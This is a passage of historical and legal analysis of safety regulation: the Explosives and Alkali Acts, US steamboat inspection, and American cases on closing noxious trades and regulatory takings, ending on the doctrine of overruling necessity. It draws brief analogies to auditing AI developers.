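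The government could then make rules for it by Order in Council, which ministers issue in the monarch's name without a new Act. An Order could ban an especially dangerous explosive, except where a continuing certificate already permitted it. The Act also allowed ministers to add substances outside the definition. In 1897 they added compressed acetylene, which people used for lighting, not as an explosive.

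A licensed manufacturer could experiment on a small scale with a new explosive similar to his existing one without a fresh licence, as long as he told the Secretary of State as soon as he had made it. He therefore gave notice only after making the first batch, which was the least predictable.

### What the casualty figures show

The Act required the inspectors to report to Parliament every year, and they did so for a very long time. The *Report of Her Majesty's Inspectors of Explosives for Northern Ireland 2004* (Northern Ireland Office, 2005) still cites the same section. The reports counted accidents, so they are the obvious place to look for evidence that licensing worked.

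The explosives inspectors thought the Act had made manufacture safer. Hopler (2006), in *Journal*, reproduces the opening of their report for 1903, when accidents in manufacture killed five people, against an annual average of 6.4 over the decade. The inspectors wrote that the average had "greatly decreased" since the Act, although the industry had grown a great deal. Fatal accidents outside the Act's control seemed to be increasing with trade.

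The Colliery Guardian (1914) reported that accidents with explosives killed 66 people in 1913. Only 18 died in manufacture, storage or transport, which the Act regulated. The other 48 died using explosives, mostly in blasting, or in miscellaneous accidents. The Evening Post's *Accidents Avoided* (1923) reported the first year without a fatal accident in any factory under the Act, but 52 people died that year in illegal manufacture and in circumstances that the Act did not cover.

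According to Hansard, explosives killed 129 people in England and Wales in the three years from 1868 to 1870, before the Act, or 43 a year. That rate cannot fairly be compared with the five deaths of 1903, which would suggest that the Act succeeded, or with the 66 of 1913, which would suggest that it failed. The 1868–70 figure does not separate manufacturing accidents from others, the 1913 figure includes deaths in blasting, which the Act did not regulate, and neither comparison allows for how much more explosive the country was using.

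The miners are also not a proper control group, because drilling next to an unexploded charge would be more dangerous than mixing powder in a shed under any law. Factory methods changed too, and the yearly numbers are small enough for one bad accident to distort them. Deaths in the regulated activities rose from 5 in 1912 to 18 in 1913.

Still, the inspectors' claim deserves some weight. Compulsory reporting should have made the count more complete after 1875, which would tend to hide an improvement, so the fall in manufacturing deaths was probably real. The rules that spread out buildings and limited the number of people in each would reduce deaths even if they prevented no explosions, but the figures don't show how much of the fall came from the rules and how much from better machinery.

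There were also very few inspectors. By 1913 their correspondence had grown 83 per cent since 1897, when the government last enlarged the staff, and they doubted that four full-time inspectors would be enough for much longer. Inspections fell that year because one of the four was busy testing safety lamps.

### A number for the alkali works

The Explosives Act regulated where a manufacturer put his buildings and what his workers could carry into them. Twelve years earlier, Parliament had tried a simpler approach with the alkali trade, which made soda for glass and soap. The first step in making soda was to treat salt with sulphuric acid, which gave off hydrochloric acid gas (then called muriatic acid) that killed crops and trees. Manufacturers could absorb the gas by sending it up a tower while water trickled down, but many did this badly or not at all.

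The Alkali Act 1863 required every alkali works to condense at least 95 per cent of its hydrochloric acid gas, and left the owner to decide how. According to Hawes (1995), in *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890*, some manufacturers agreed the figure with Lord Derby before the parliamentary inquiry met. Derby and other landowners around St Helens, a Lancashire industrial town, led the campaign for a law.

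They had reasons to be helpful. In January 1863 a county court awarded a farmer £11 against a copper smelter in the town. The judge thought a victim could recover his whole loss from any one of the firms that had polluted his land, even if there were fifty of them. Higher courts later rejected this view, but until then government inspection must have seemed quite attractive by comparison.

The first inspector was Robert Angus Smith, a chemist who preferred advice to prosecution. He found that some works were letting 40 per cent of the gas escape and that 16 per cent was very common. Many owners did not know how much they were releasing, and some who had thought themselves blameless were releasing several times the legal amount.

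Derby reported Smith's first results to the House of Lords in May 1865, as Hansard records. After about a year of inspection, all 64 works on Smith's list met the standard. On average they condensed 98.72 per cent and released 1.28 per cent. Thirty-three released either nothing or 0.1 per cent, and only five released as much as 4 per cent.

Derby also told the House, wrongly, that the weekly escape had fallen from 4,000 tons to 43. He was comparing liquid acid, three-quarters of it water, with dry gas. The 43 tons was 1.28 per cent of the 3,325 tons of dry gas that the industry generated each week. Smith estimated that about 1,000 tons of dry gas had escaped each week before the Act. On that estimate, the escape fell by about 96 per cent, which is still remarkable for one year.

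Complying with the Alkali Act was cheap. One large works that had been paying its neighbours £150 a year in damages met the standard by spending £300 on alterations. Some firms could also use the acid they recovered to make bleaching powder. The Act is a rather easy test of regulation, because the remedy already existed and often paid for itself. The minister who replied to Derby warned that extending the Act to other trades would depend greatly on the manufacturers' approval.

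### The limit of 1874 and "best practicable means"

Under a percentage limit, a factory that doubles its output can double its pollution and still comply. At 1865 production levels, the 5 per cent allowance would have let the industry release 166 tons of acid gas a week, almost four times what it actually released. An inspector also had to work out how much gas a factory generated before he could tell what share had escaped.

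The Alkali Act 1874 added a second limit of one-fifth of a grain of the acid (about 13 milligrams) in each cubic foot of air, smoke or gas leaving the chimney. An inspector could check this by drawing a sample from the flue. An owner could meet the new limit by blowing more air up the chimney, but this did not change the percentage of acid he had condensed, which the old rule still governed. Neither rule limited the number of works in a town or their combined emissions.

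Parliament had no numerical limit to set for several other gases, including hydrogen sulphide, so the 1874 Act required owners to use the "best practicable means" of preventing their escape. In practice, an inspector compared a works with what similar works had achieved and considered what the owner could reasonably afford. The standard could therefore become stricter as methods improved, without another Act. It also suited Smith, who saw the inspector's job as spreading good methods from one works to another.

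The word "practicable" is the weakness, because manufacturers knew the most about the available methods and their cost, and could always say that a proposed remedy did not work yet. Without a numerical limit, an inspector had to win an argument about engineering and money instead of showing that the owner had exceeded the limit.

In 1881 Parliament extended the system to more trades, and the inspectors became responsible for many hundreds of works. They still prosecuted rarely, and this remained true well into the twentieth century. The low number of prosecutions could mean that almost everyone complied, or that the inspectors had grown too friendly with the trade.

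### St Helens

St Helens, where the campaign had begun, did not get clean air. Hawes agrees that the inspectors eventually brought the acid gas under control there, although the first two prosecutions under the Act were both against St Helens firms. But the firms used only some of the condensed acid and poured much of the rest into the Sankey Brook and its tributaries, where it mixed with liquid oozing from huge heaps of sulphurous alkali waste. The mixture gave off hydrogen sulphide, and people could detect its rotten-egg smell up to eight miles away.

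The Act had helped to make water pollution worse. It applied only to acid that left through the chimney, so an owner could comply by tipping the acid into a stream instead.

The town's medical officer, Robert McNicoll, believed that the gas was making people ill, especially infants. One manufacturer said that working in chlorine promoted vigorous health, and blamed his labourers' congested lungs on drink. In June 1873 the council asked the firms to stop dumping acid, but agreed to delay the ban until they found an arrangement that suited them, which they did not do.

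In January 1877 the firms finally promised to stop discharging acid into the brook. They were making more bleaching powder and had less acid to throw away. Then the powder's price fell and the soda trade slumped, and by 1880 the volume of acid in the brook had gradually returned to its old level. Chemists had developed ways to recover sulphur from the waste, but the firms thought them expensive and uncertain.

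Smith had distrusted the promise from the start. The Alkali Act 1881 made it an offence to let the acid and alkali wastes mix, and in October 1882 he wrote to the manufacturers that recovering the sulphur was urgent. He got no satisfactory answer and died before he could act on his warning. The offence was hard to prove because the heaps covered more than 50 hectares, some were decades old, and an inspector could not easily show whose waste was draining from them.

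Local politics did not help, since an alkali manufacturer was mayor for the borough's first five years and about a sixth of the population depended on the trade. But by the early 1880s the council wanted an inspector who lived in the town, because it suspected that firms released gas at night when the inspector was at home in Liverpool. Smith objected that the council only wanted somebody to lie in wait for offenders. The government sent a resident inspector anyway, and by 1885 McNicoll could report that the only acid escapes were accidental. This suggests that Smith's friendly approach was not enough.

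By 1890 the air was better, but Hawes gives much of the credit to the Solvay process, a rival way of making soda that ruined many of the old works. The firms left the old waste heaps untouched until the twentieth century. St Helens may have been an unusually hard case, because manufacturers in north-east England could dump their waste at sea, and Hawes says that historians need to check whether other districts had the same trouble. His study is consistent with Smith's figures for acid gas, but it makes them look like a success with one pollutant that was cheap to remove and easy to measure.

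### Steamboats

America's first national safety inspections were for steamboats. Congress could order them under its commerce power, which plainly covered boats that carried people along the great rivers. The boats' high-pressure boilers often burst, and the Patent Office later counted some 230 explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people.

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing well over a hundred people. That July Congress passed an act requiring owners to have the hull inspected once a year and the boilers every six months, and to employ experienced engineers. The act made negligent crew guilty of manslaughter if passengers died. In a suit for damages, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the defence could show otherwise.

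The act failed mainly because it did not define a safe boiler. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, who had to be "skilled and competent", but nobody tested their skill. The statute set no limit on steam pressure and required no particular test. An inspector could look at a boiler, certify that it was sound and collect five dollars from the owner, so a strict inspector risked losing business to a more lenient one. Engineers did not need a licence. Better information was available, since the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had used federal money to study why boilers burst and had published its findings two years earlier.

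A series of disasters in the early 1850s persuaded Congress to try again. The act of August 1852 created a proper inspection service, with nine supervising inspectors appointed by the President and local inspectors on government salaries. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. A standard boiler, 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to withstand 165 in the test. Testing with water is much safer than testing with steam, because a boiler that fails will leak or split instead of exploding.

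The act also required a safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. Engineers and pilots on passenger boats needed licences, which the inspectors could revoke. An owner whose boat failed inspection got no certificate and could not lawfully carry passengers.

Explosions on passenger boats seem to have killed far fewer people in the years just after 1852 than in the years just before. It is hard to say how much of this the act achieved. Congress had legislated after an exceptionally bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely anyway, and railways were beginning to take passengers off the rivers. The counts before and after also came from different sources. But deaths do seem to have fallen, which one cannot say of the years after 1838.

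The act did not cover freight boats, ferries or tugs until Congress widened the law in 1871. It also did not always prevent explosions on the boats it covered. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a legal capacity of 376, blew up on the Mississippi with more than 2,000 people on board, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. Well over a thousand died. Inspectors had passed its boilers earlier that month, but one began to leak on the voyage, and a mechanic hurriedly patched it a few days before the explosion.

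### Measuring, inspecting and refusing

An inspector needs a measurement that tracks the danger. A pressure test is a good measure of a boiler's safety on the day of the test, but the *Sultana*'s certificate did not show whether a boiler was still safe after someone had patched it. In St Helens the chimney reading was accurate but did not include the acid in the brook. Weight worked better for gunpowder because a pound of powder is dangerous wherever the owner puts it, although the explosives inspectors still needed rules about distance and numbers of workers.

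The measurement is of little use unless the person making it is competent and independent of the owner. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 were neither. Smith knew more about escaping gas than most of the men releasing it, so they listened to him. People who propose audits of AI developers have a similar problem finding qualified, independent inspectors, since much of the expertise is inside the companies.

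Whether an inspector needs the power to refuse a licence or only the power to punish depends on how the harm happens. Acid gas did its damage week after week, so Smith could find an excess, warn the owner and prosecute him if he ignored the warning. The neighbours had lost some crops by then, but the owner still had a reason to improve. An explosion does its damage at once, so acting after the first harm is too late. The canal company stopped carrying gunpowder altogether twelve days after the *Tilbury* blew up, but that could not help the three people on board. The Explosives Act therefore put its main check before the factory opened.

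## Moving and closing noxious trades without paying their owners

The Explosives Act let most existing factories stay where they were. American states were often harder on noxious trades, lawful businesses such as slaughtering or bone boiling whose smell, waste or danger harmed their surroundings. A legislature could order such a business to move or close even if it had been there before its neighbours, and usually paid the owner nothing.

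The gentlest method was to assign these trades a place in advance. In 1692, the year it required brick or stone walls in Boston, the Massachusetts legislature told the officers of Boston, Salem and other market towns to choose places for slaughterhouses, distilleries and the houses where people melted tallow or dressed leather. New York had ordered the tanners' pits out of the town in 1676. A butcher who had yet to build could live with a rule like this, but it was much worse for one who already had a working slaughterhouse on the wrong street. (A neighbour could also bring a private nuisance suit, but he had to prove harm to his own land and often had to wait until it had begun.)

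### The New York burial grounds

Some of the earliest law on owners who were there first concerned graves. In 1823 New York's Common Council banned burials in lower Manhattan under a power the legislature had given it ten years earlier. The version of the by-law recited in *Mayor v. Slack* (1824) passed on 31 March and took effect after 1 June, so the churches had about two months to find somewhere else to bury their dead. The penalty was $250.

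The churches' rights to their land were well documented. Trinity Church held its churchyard under a royal grant of 1697, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted in *Fertilizing Company v. Hyde Park* (1878). In the New York Supreme Court's *Same v. Same* (1827), the defendant relied on a 1708 grant from the city that required the church to use the ground for burials and promised that it could charge fees for them. The Presbyterians who lost in 1826 had a similar deed. According to Savage, in *Corporation of Brick Presbyterian Church v. Mayor of New York*, the city had conveyed their land in 1766 for a church or a cemetery and had forbidden private secular uses.

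The churches argued that they were worse off than ordinary owners. A man who may not store powder in his warehouse can store flour instead, but land restricted to burials is worth nothing to its holder once burials stop. In *Coates v. Mayor, Aldermen & Commonalty of City of N.Y.* (1827), the Supreme Court of Judicature admitted this effect but upheld the by-law. The judges reasoned that if an owner could escape regulation by splitting up the uses of his land, somebody could grant a lot solely for storing gunpowder, and the powder could stay there after a town had grown up around it.

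That answer is convincing when two private people write the deed, but less so when the city wrote the restriction itself, as it did in 1708, and then relies on the general rule to avoid paying for the consequences.

The judges also rejected any defence based on having been there first. They held that every buyer "is bound to know, at his peril" that a harmless use may become harmful when people move in nearby. They did not think the city had taken any property, because nobody had entered the churchyards and the public gained only what it gains whenever a nuisance stops.

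The statute let the city ban burials only if it found this necessary, and the by-law did not mention any such finding. The court replied that "necessary" meant little more than expedient, and that by passing the by-law the council had implicitly made the finding. No jury could reopen it. The ban had followed a yellow fever epidemic in 1822, which many doctors blamed on vapours from crowded graves. Mosquitoes carry yellow fever, so closing the churchyards did nothing against it, and a court that treated the council's judgment as conclusive had no way of discovering the mistake. (A jury in 1827 would very likely have made the same one.)

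### The butchers of New Orleans

In 1869 people in New Orleans feared another cholera epidemic. According to Balkan's *Revisiting the Slaughter-House Cases (1873)*, the Louisiana legislature blamed cholera on polluted water, and slaughterhouse waste was a large part of the pollution. The legislature decided to move all the slaughtering downriver.

The act gave a new company, the Crescent City Live-Stock Landing and Slaughter-House Company, less than three months to build a slaughterhouse that could handle 500 animals a day. Every other slaughterhouse in three parishes then had to close. The parishes covered 1,154 square miles, and about 1,000 people there worked in the meat trade. The company had to admit any butcher who wanted to use its building, or pay a $250 fine each time it refused. It could charge him a dollar per head of cattle and 50 cents per hog, and it kept the heads, feet and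 entrails of everything except hogs. Its privilege was to last 25 years.

The company also sued people who slaughtered elsewhere, and it kept half the fines, much as New York's informers had kept the powder they reported. Justice Miller, who wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), expected the company's self-interest to do more for enforcement than "the ordinary efforts of the officers of the law."

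The butchers complained that the act destroyed their trade. Miller answered that any butcher could still kill and sell his own meat if he did so in the designated place and paid to use the building. He thought it beyond dispute that a legislature could decide where a great city's slaughtering should happen, and that decision would mean little if anyone could slaughter somewhere else. He defended the monopoly by arguing that nobody would have objected if the city had run the slaughterhouse on the same terms, so the legislature could give the job to a company.

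Four of the nine justices dissented. Justice Field accepted that the state could move slaughterhouses out of the city and inspect the animals, but he saw no health reason why only one company should profit. He was probably right, since several firms could have built on the downriver land. One large building is easier to inspect, but a legislature could have required inspection without creating a monopoly. Miller wrote much less about the butchers who had to close their own slaughterhouses, and he gave no figure for their losses.

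### A charter for fifty years

Until 1897 the federal requirement to compensate owners for taken property did not bind the states. Companies relied instead on the Constitution's Contract Clause, which forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts. The Supreme Court had held in *Dartmouth College* (1819) that a corporate charter is such a contract. A company chartered to brew beer therefore thought the state had promised to let it do so.

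The Boston Beer Company was chartered in 1828 "for the purpose of manufacturing malt liquors in all their varieties". Massachusetts prohibited the sale of such liquors in 1869, and officers seized some of the company's beer on its way to be sold. In *Beer Company v. Massachusetts* (1877), Justice Bradley ruled against the company for two reasons. Its charter incorporated an older statute that let the legislature repeal or change it. Even without that clause, Bradley held, the charter gave the company no greater right to brew than any citizen had, and no legislature could bargain away its power to protect health, safety and morals, a principle for which he cited *salus populi suprema lex*.

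Bradley said he did not mean that the state could take existing property without paying for it. The company might have owned its beer before the law passed, but it had not tried to prove this.

*Hyde Park*, decided the following year, was a harder case because the state had authorized the business that became a nuisance. In 1867 Illinois chartered the Northwestern Fertilizing Company for fifty years to carry away the enormous quantities of offal from Chicago's slaughterhouses and turn it into fertilizer. The charter allowed works anywhere south of a line across Cook County, and the company's works stood in a nearly empty swamp about thirteen miles from the city. The village of Hyde Park then grew up around them, and the Illinois courts found that the stench caused nausea for miles.

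In 1869 the legislature gave the village wide powers over nuisances, but postponed their use against the company for two years. The village later forbade anyone to carry offal through it. In January 1873 it arrested the crew of a train bringing offal to the works on the only railway that reached the site, and a court fined each of them fifty dollars.

Justice Swayne's majority opinion treated the company's charter as a licence that was good until the state revoked it. He read charters strictly against the companies that held them, and this one did not promise immunity from nuisance laws. Three days before granting it, the legislature had protected the trade through an exemption in the village's charter, which it could amend at any time. Swayne inferred that the legislature had deliberately left such a promise out of the company's charter. He also relied on *Coates* to hold that arriving first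 was no defence, writing that the owner of a nuisance must end it when people come to live nearby.

Justice Strong dissented. He argued that Illinois had knowingly put a small nuisance in a swamp to relieve hundreds of thousands of people of a larger one, and that the company had spent more than $200,000 on the works. Swayne's best reply was that the works were running before the company got its charter, so the owners could not have spent all of that money in reliance on the charter.

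Justice Miller accepted much of Strong's argument but still voted for the village. He thought the charter was a real contract about a nuisance, and that if the public good required the company's rights to end, "let the entire community pay therefor". But he thought the company had a right to operate somewhere south of the line, not at this particular spot, so Hyde Park could make it move. The problem, as the company's lawyer had already pointed out, was that each village the company moved to could pass the same ordinance.

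The Crescent City company eventually fared no better than the breweries. Louisiana's constitution of 1879 abolished its monopoly after ten of the promised 25 years. The company sought an injunction against a competing slaughterhouse, the Butchers' Union, arguing that the new constitution impaired the contract in its charter. Miller, who had upheld the monopoly in 1873, wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Butchers' Union v. Crescent City* (1884), which held that the state could not contract away its power over public health.

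### Alger's wharf

Cyrus Alger, an iron founder, owned land on Boston harbour. A colonial ordinance of the 1640s had given shore owners the flats in front of their land, down to the low-water mark or for 100 rods (1,650 feet), whichever came first, but did not let them stop boats from passing. Alger built a wharf on his flats, and part of it crossed a line beyond which the legislature had forbidden building. The state prosecuted him, although the wharf did not obstruct navigation.

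Shaw, in *Commonwealth v. Alger* (1851), upheld the law in an opinion that American judges cited for the rest of the century. His argument has five steps:

1. Every owner holds his property on the understanding that he will not use it to injure other owners or the community.
2. The legislature may pass reasonable laws to prevent such injuries.
3. Such a law is different from eminent domain. When a town stops a man from filling his warehouse with gunpowder, it has no wish to use the warehouse itself. It is only restraining an injurious use, so it has taken nothing and owes nothing.
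4. The duty not to injure others is too vague to follow. Everybody might agree that a slaughterhouse 200 feet from a village is too near and that one 2,000 feet away is not, but a butcher needs to know where in between he may build.
5. The legislature may therefore fix a distance, or draw a line, and punish anyone who crosses it without proving that he did any harm.

This works well for a powder store. Alger's wharf is a harder case because it did no harm. Shaw's reason for denying compensation was that nobody has a right to a noxious use, and he cited *sic utere tuo*. That reason doesn't apply if the use is not noxious, which leaves only the need for a clear rule to justify the denial.

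The need for a clear rule explains why a court should not let every wharf owner call pilots to testify that ships can get past, but not why Alger should bear the cost. The legislature could have drawn the same line and paid the people it stopped from building.

Shaw gave other reasons that are more helpful. The line restrained every owner on that shore alike. An owner who extended his wharf while his neighbours could not would have slowed the current and filled their berths with mud, so each owner gained from the limit on the others. Shaw conceded that the objection would be "much more formidable" if the law had singled out one proprietor. Unlike title to a farm, Alger's title had always included a reservation for passing boats. The law also applied only to what people built after it passed. Part of Alger's wharf was apparently older than the line, and the court held that he could not be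 punished for that part.

Another of Shaw's arguments in the opinion is much weaker. He wrote that all property in Massachusetts came directly or indirectly from the government, and that its owners therefore hold it subject to regulation for the common good. If that excused the state from paying, the state could also take a man's house for a courthouse without paying, but Shaw agreed that it had to pay in that case.

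Shaw also relied on both maxims. He defined the police power broadly, as the power to make reasonable laws for "the good and welfare of the commonwealth", which is *salus populi*, but his argument against compensation depends on the narrower idea of preventing injury. A judge who adopts both his definition and his conclusion can end up excusing the state from compensating owners under almost any reasonable law.

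### How much an owner could lose

Emery Mayo opened a slaughterhouse in Watertown, Massachusetts, without the written consent of the selectmen, the town's elected officers. An 1871 statute required that consent in every town with more than 4,000 inhabitants but exempted slaughterhouses already in business. Mayo argued that his trade was lawful and had not yet become a nuisance.

Colt, in *Inhabitants of Watertown v. Mayo* (1872), replied that the law may act before any harm occurs, because "Exposure to danger is itself an injury." A rule about possession needs this broad reading of *sic utere tuo*, and Colt applied it to a business that had harmed nobody as far as the court knew. Like Chief Justice Weston in Maine, he presumed that the common benefits of the law reward the owner it restrains. A butcher's reward, perhaps a small one, was that nobody else could open a slaughterhouse next to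 his without permission. Colt set one limit, which was that courts would step in if a health law was a disguise for something else.

Twenty years later, Thomas Parks and another man blasted rock with gunpowder in Somerville without a permit. In *Commonwealth v. Parks* (1892), Holmes upheld the city ordinance that required one. He wrote that a legislature may move the line between nuisances and lawful uses in either direction, even if this reduces the value of somebody's land. He added that if a city may ban blasting altogether, it may also allow it only with a permit.

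Holmes was more cautious than Shaw or Colt about compensation. He thought a complete ban on blasting might be invalid in some Massachusetts towns, depending on their industries. He wrote that the Somerville rule did not interfere with ownership "to such an extent as necessarily to require compensation", which suggests that another rule might. Neither his opinion nor Colt's gives the owner's loss in dollars.

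Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, and in 1880 the voters amended the state constitution to prohibit liquor. Both sides agreed that his building was worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else, so prohibition had cost him at least three-quarters of its value. Unlike the Boston company, Mugler could show that his property had existed before the law. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), Justice Harlan held that this made no difference. He reasoned that the state had only forbidden a use it considered injurious. It had not taken the brewery, which Mugler could still use for lawful purposes, and it did not have to pay people for ceasing to injure the community.

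J. C. Hadacheck lost far more. In 1902 he bought eight acres outside Los Angeles with a bed of good clay, where he dug pits and built kilns to make bricks. The city expanded around him and then banned brickmaking in the district. He said the land was worth about $800,000 for brickmaking and at most $60,000 for anything else. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for continuing to make bricks there. Justice McKenna wrote that private interests must yield to a growing city's progress. He noted that the ordinance did not stop Hadacheck from digging the clay and firing it elsewhere, although Hadacheck said this would cost too much.

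The Los Angeles case is an extreme application of the rule in *Coates*. Neighbours complained of smoke and dust, so the harm was real, but almost nobody lived nearby when Hadacheck bought the land.

### When regulation goes too far

Holmes returned to the question of degree thirty years after *Parks*, when he was on the United States Supreme Court. In 1878 the Pennsylvania Coal Company had sold the surface of some land and kept the coal underneath. The buyer accepted in the deed that mining might make the ground sink, and gave up any claim for damage. In 1921 Pennsylvania banned mining that would cause occupied houses to subside, and the Mahons, who by then owned the house on the land, sued to stop the company from digging beneath it.

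In *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), Holmes held that the ban was unconstitutional unless the state paid. He admitted that government could hardly go on if it had to compensate people for every fall in value that a law causes, but wrote that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking." This is the origin of what American lawyers now call a regulatory taking, a restriction so severe that the Constitution requires compensation as if the state had taken the property. *The “Necessary” History of Property and Liberty* (Epstein 2003) dates the term to the 1970s or 1980s.

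The decision is hard to reconcile with *Coates*, where the New York judges had refused to let owners put uses of land beyond regulation by dividing them up in deeds. Holmes gave great weight to such a division, in which the Mahons' predecessor had bought the surface without the right to have it supported. Justice Brandeis dissented on the older ground that the state was only prohibiting a dangerous use. He also thought the court should compare the value of the coal the company had to leave in the ground with the value of the whole property.

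Holmes did not say how far a regulation could go before the government owed compensation. The Court first tried to list the considerations in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), when it refused compensation to the owners of Grand Central Terminal, who wanted to build an office tower over it. It told judges to consider the owner's economic loss, his reasonable expectations when he invested and the character of the government's action. In *Keystone Bituminous Coal v. DeBenedictis* (1987) the Court upheld another Pennsylvania law against subsidence, much like the one Holmes had struck down. The law required the companies to leave some coal in the ground, which amounted to less than 2 per cent of what they owned.

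In 1986 David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, where he meant to build houses as his neighbours had. In 1988 the state banned new houses that close to the sea, and a trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) the Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Scalia, that a state must pay when it removes all economically beneficial use of land.

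The state would not have to pay if the use was already unlawful under background principles of its property and nuisance law. Scalia's example was a nuclear plant that turns out to stand on an earthquake fault. The state can order the owner to remove it, even if the land has no other use, because the owner never had a right to run a reactor there. He added that new knowledge or changed circumstances can make a use a nuisance when it was not one before.

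Scalia thought that a competent legislature could describe almost any law as preventing a harm, so courts could not simply ask whether a law does so. The legislature could describe a ban on beach houses as preventing damage to the dunes or as providing the public with an unspoiled beach. His exception covers uses that the courts would have forbidden without the new statute. In *Parks*, Holmes had let the legislature move the line between nuisances and lawful uses. Under *Lucas* it can still do so, but it has to pay the owner if the change deprives the land of all its value.

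On remand, the South Carolina courts found no background rule that barred Lucas from building houses on his lots. The state bought the lots and then resold them for building, which weakened its claim that houses there were dangerous.

Under the rule, a small difference in the size of a loss can decide whether an owner is paid. Lucas won his case after losing the entire value of his land, but Hadacheck received nothing for a loss of 92 per cent. Scalia acknowledged that an owner who loses 95 per cent may recover nothing, and thought such all-or-nothing results were common in the law.

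The Supreme Court has since added to these rules without replacing them. In 2002 it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not a total loss, because the land would regain its value. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) it held that California had to pay farmers if the state made them admit union organisers to their land, but said that ordinary health and safety inspections required as a condition of a permit would generally be lawful.

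As of 2026, a government has to pay if it occupies property, takes it away or destroys all the value of land, unless the exception for background law applies. For anything less, judges weigh the *Penn Central* considerations, and owners usually lose. Hadacheck's loss and expectations would strongly support his claim today, but the character of the law would weigh against it because the city was trying to stop smoke in a residential district.

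Goods get less protection than land. Scalia remarked in *Lucas* that anyone who owns personal property ought to know that a new regulation might make it worthless. A federal appeals court relied on this remark in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020) to uphold a ban on devices that make rifles fire faster. Owners had to get rid of theirs or seek federal permission to keep them, and the state paid them nothing. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the government may not take goods for itself without paying, in a case about a scheme that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. A company barred from running an AI model it had already trained would probably have to argue about which of these cases its own resembled.

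### Why the owner should bear the cost

The older cases leave an unfairness. Hadacheck lost some $740,000 so that everybody in Los Angeles could gain a little from cleaner air. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court said the compensation requirement was meant to stop the government from forcing a few people to carry burdens that in fairness belong to the public as a whole. If closing the brickyard was worth more to the city than it cost Hadacheck, the city could have paid him and still come out ahead; otherwise, it should have let him keep operating.

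Epstein accepts that a state may control nuisances, but he wants judges to check that it is doing so. He complains that when judges defer to the legislature, they look for some advantage in a law and then stop, so that "no one may tote up the minuses." *Coates* fits his description well, since the judges there let the council decide whether its ban was necessary.

Defenders of the old rule answer that nobody acquires a right to endanger others. If the fertilizer works was poisoning the air, the villagers were already suffering nausea and could not sell their houses. Compensation would have made them also pay to be rid of something the company had no right to impose on them. Compensation can also encourage the wrong investments. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, showed that owners who expect full compensation will invest too much in land that the public may later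 need. Someone planning a powder mill near a growing town ought to consider that the town may later force it to move or close.

This answer is convincing for Hyde Park's stench and for gunpowder stored next to houses. It does not cover Alger, whose wharf endangered nobody. It is also weaker when the owner could not have foreseen the danger, or when the state had encouraged the business, as Illinois did when it chartered the fertilizer company. Those owners may have no right to continue, but they have a fair claim to some help with the cost of stopping.

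Legislatures often gave such help when the courts did not require it. Hyde Park had to wait two years before it could act, and Watertown's existing slaughterhouses stayed open. Shaw particularly admired a Massachusetts act of 1741 on mill dams, which were blocking salmon and shad on their way upriver to spawn. The act required every owner to open a passage for the fish, and most had to pay for the work themselves. But the province repaid the initial cost to owners whose dams dated from before 1709, because they had no statutory warning against blocking the fish when they built, though they had to maintain the passages at their own expense afterwards.

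## Destroying property and confining people in fires and epidemics

New York's churches had time to prepare for the ban on burials, but the owner of a house in a fire's path might have only a few minutes. Officials who destroyed such houses relied on overruling necessity, the common-law doctrine that imminent public danger justifies destroying or entering private property.

A person who relied on the doctrine had to show that the danger was imminent, leaving no time to go to a court or legislature, and that no lesser remedy would have worked. He also had to show that he acted in good faith, to stop the danger and not, say, to ruin a competitor. If he proved all this, the owner could not make him pay. Judges disagreed about whether the danger had to be real or only had to seem real at the time.

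### From saltpetre to burning houses

Later lawyers relied on two cases reported by Sir Edward Coke, the English chief justice, though neither involved a fire. The Saltpetre Case of 1606 concerned the men who collected saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, for the king. *Lord Coke, the Saltpeter Case* (2019) describes how they dug up the floors of houses, barns and stables, took carts to haul the saltpetre away, and did not pay for it or the damage.

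The judges agreed that the king could take saltpetre, because the defence of the realm depended on it and foreign suppliers might cut England off. But his men had to leave the property in as good a state as they found it. They could not weaken the walls or foundations of any building, or dig up the floor of a house where people lived. The judges mentioned fires only as an illustration, saying that people may pull down a house next to a burning one to save a town, and that the owner cannot sue them.

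The king therefore had to repair a barn floor after digging for saltpetre, while a man who destroyed a whole house to stop a fire owed nothing. The difference makes some sense, since the king needed saltpetre every year and could plan for the repairs, and a house next to a fire would probably have burned anyway.

In Mouse's Case (1608), a barge was carrying 47 passengers from Gravesend to London when it was caught in a storm. One passenger threw Mouse's casket, which contained £113, overboard. Mouse sued him and lost, because the evidence showed that the passengers would otherwise have drowned. Coke reported that if the ferryman had overloaded the barge, the owners of the lost goods could recover from him, but if only the storm was to blame, "everyone ought to bear his loss". He compared this to pulling down a house in a fire.

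### The lord mayor and the Great Fire

American judges justified the doctrine with a story about the London fire of 1666. In *Respublica v. Sparhawk* (1788), a Philadelphia merchant wanted Pennsylvania to pay for flour that officials had moved out of the city during the Revolution to keep it from the British, who captured it anyway. Chief Justice McKean ruled against him, citing a "memorable instance of folly" recorded by the historian Lord Clarendon. The lord mayor of London had refused to pull down forty wooden houses, or to move the furniture of lawyers who were away on circuit, because he feared being sued for trespass. McKean said that half the city burned as a result.

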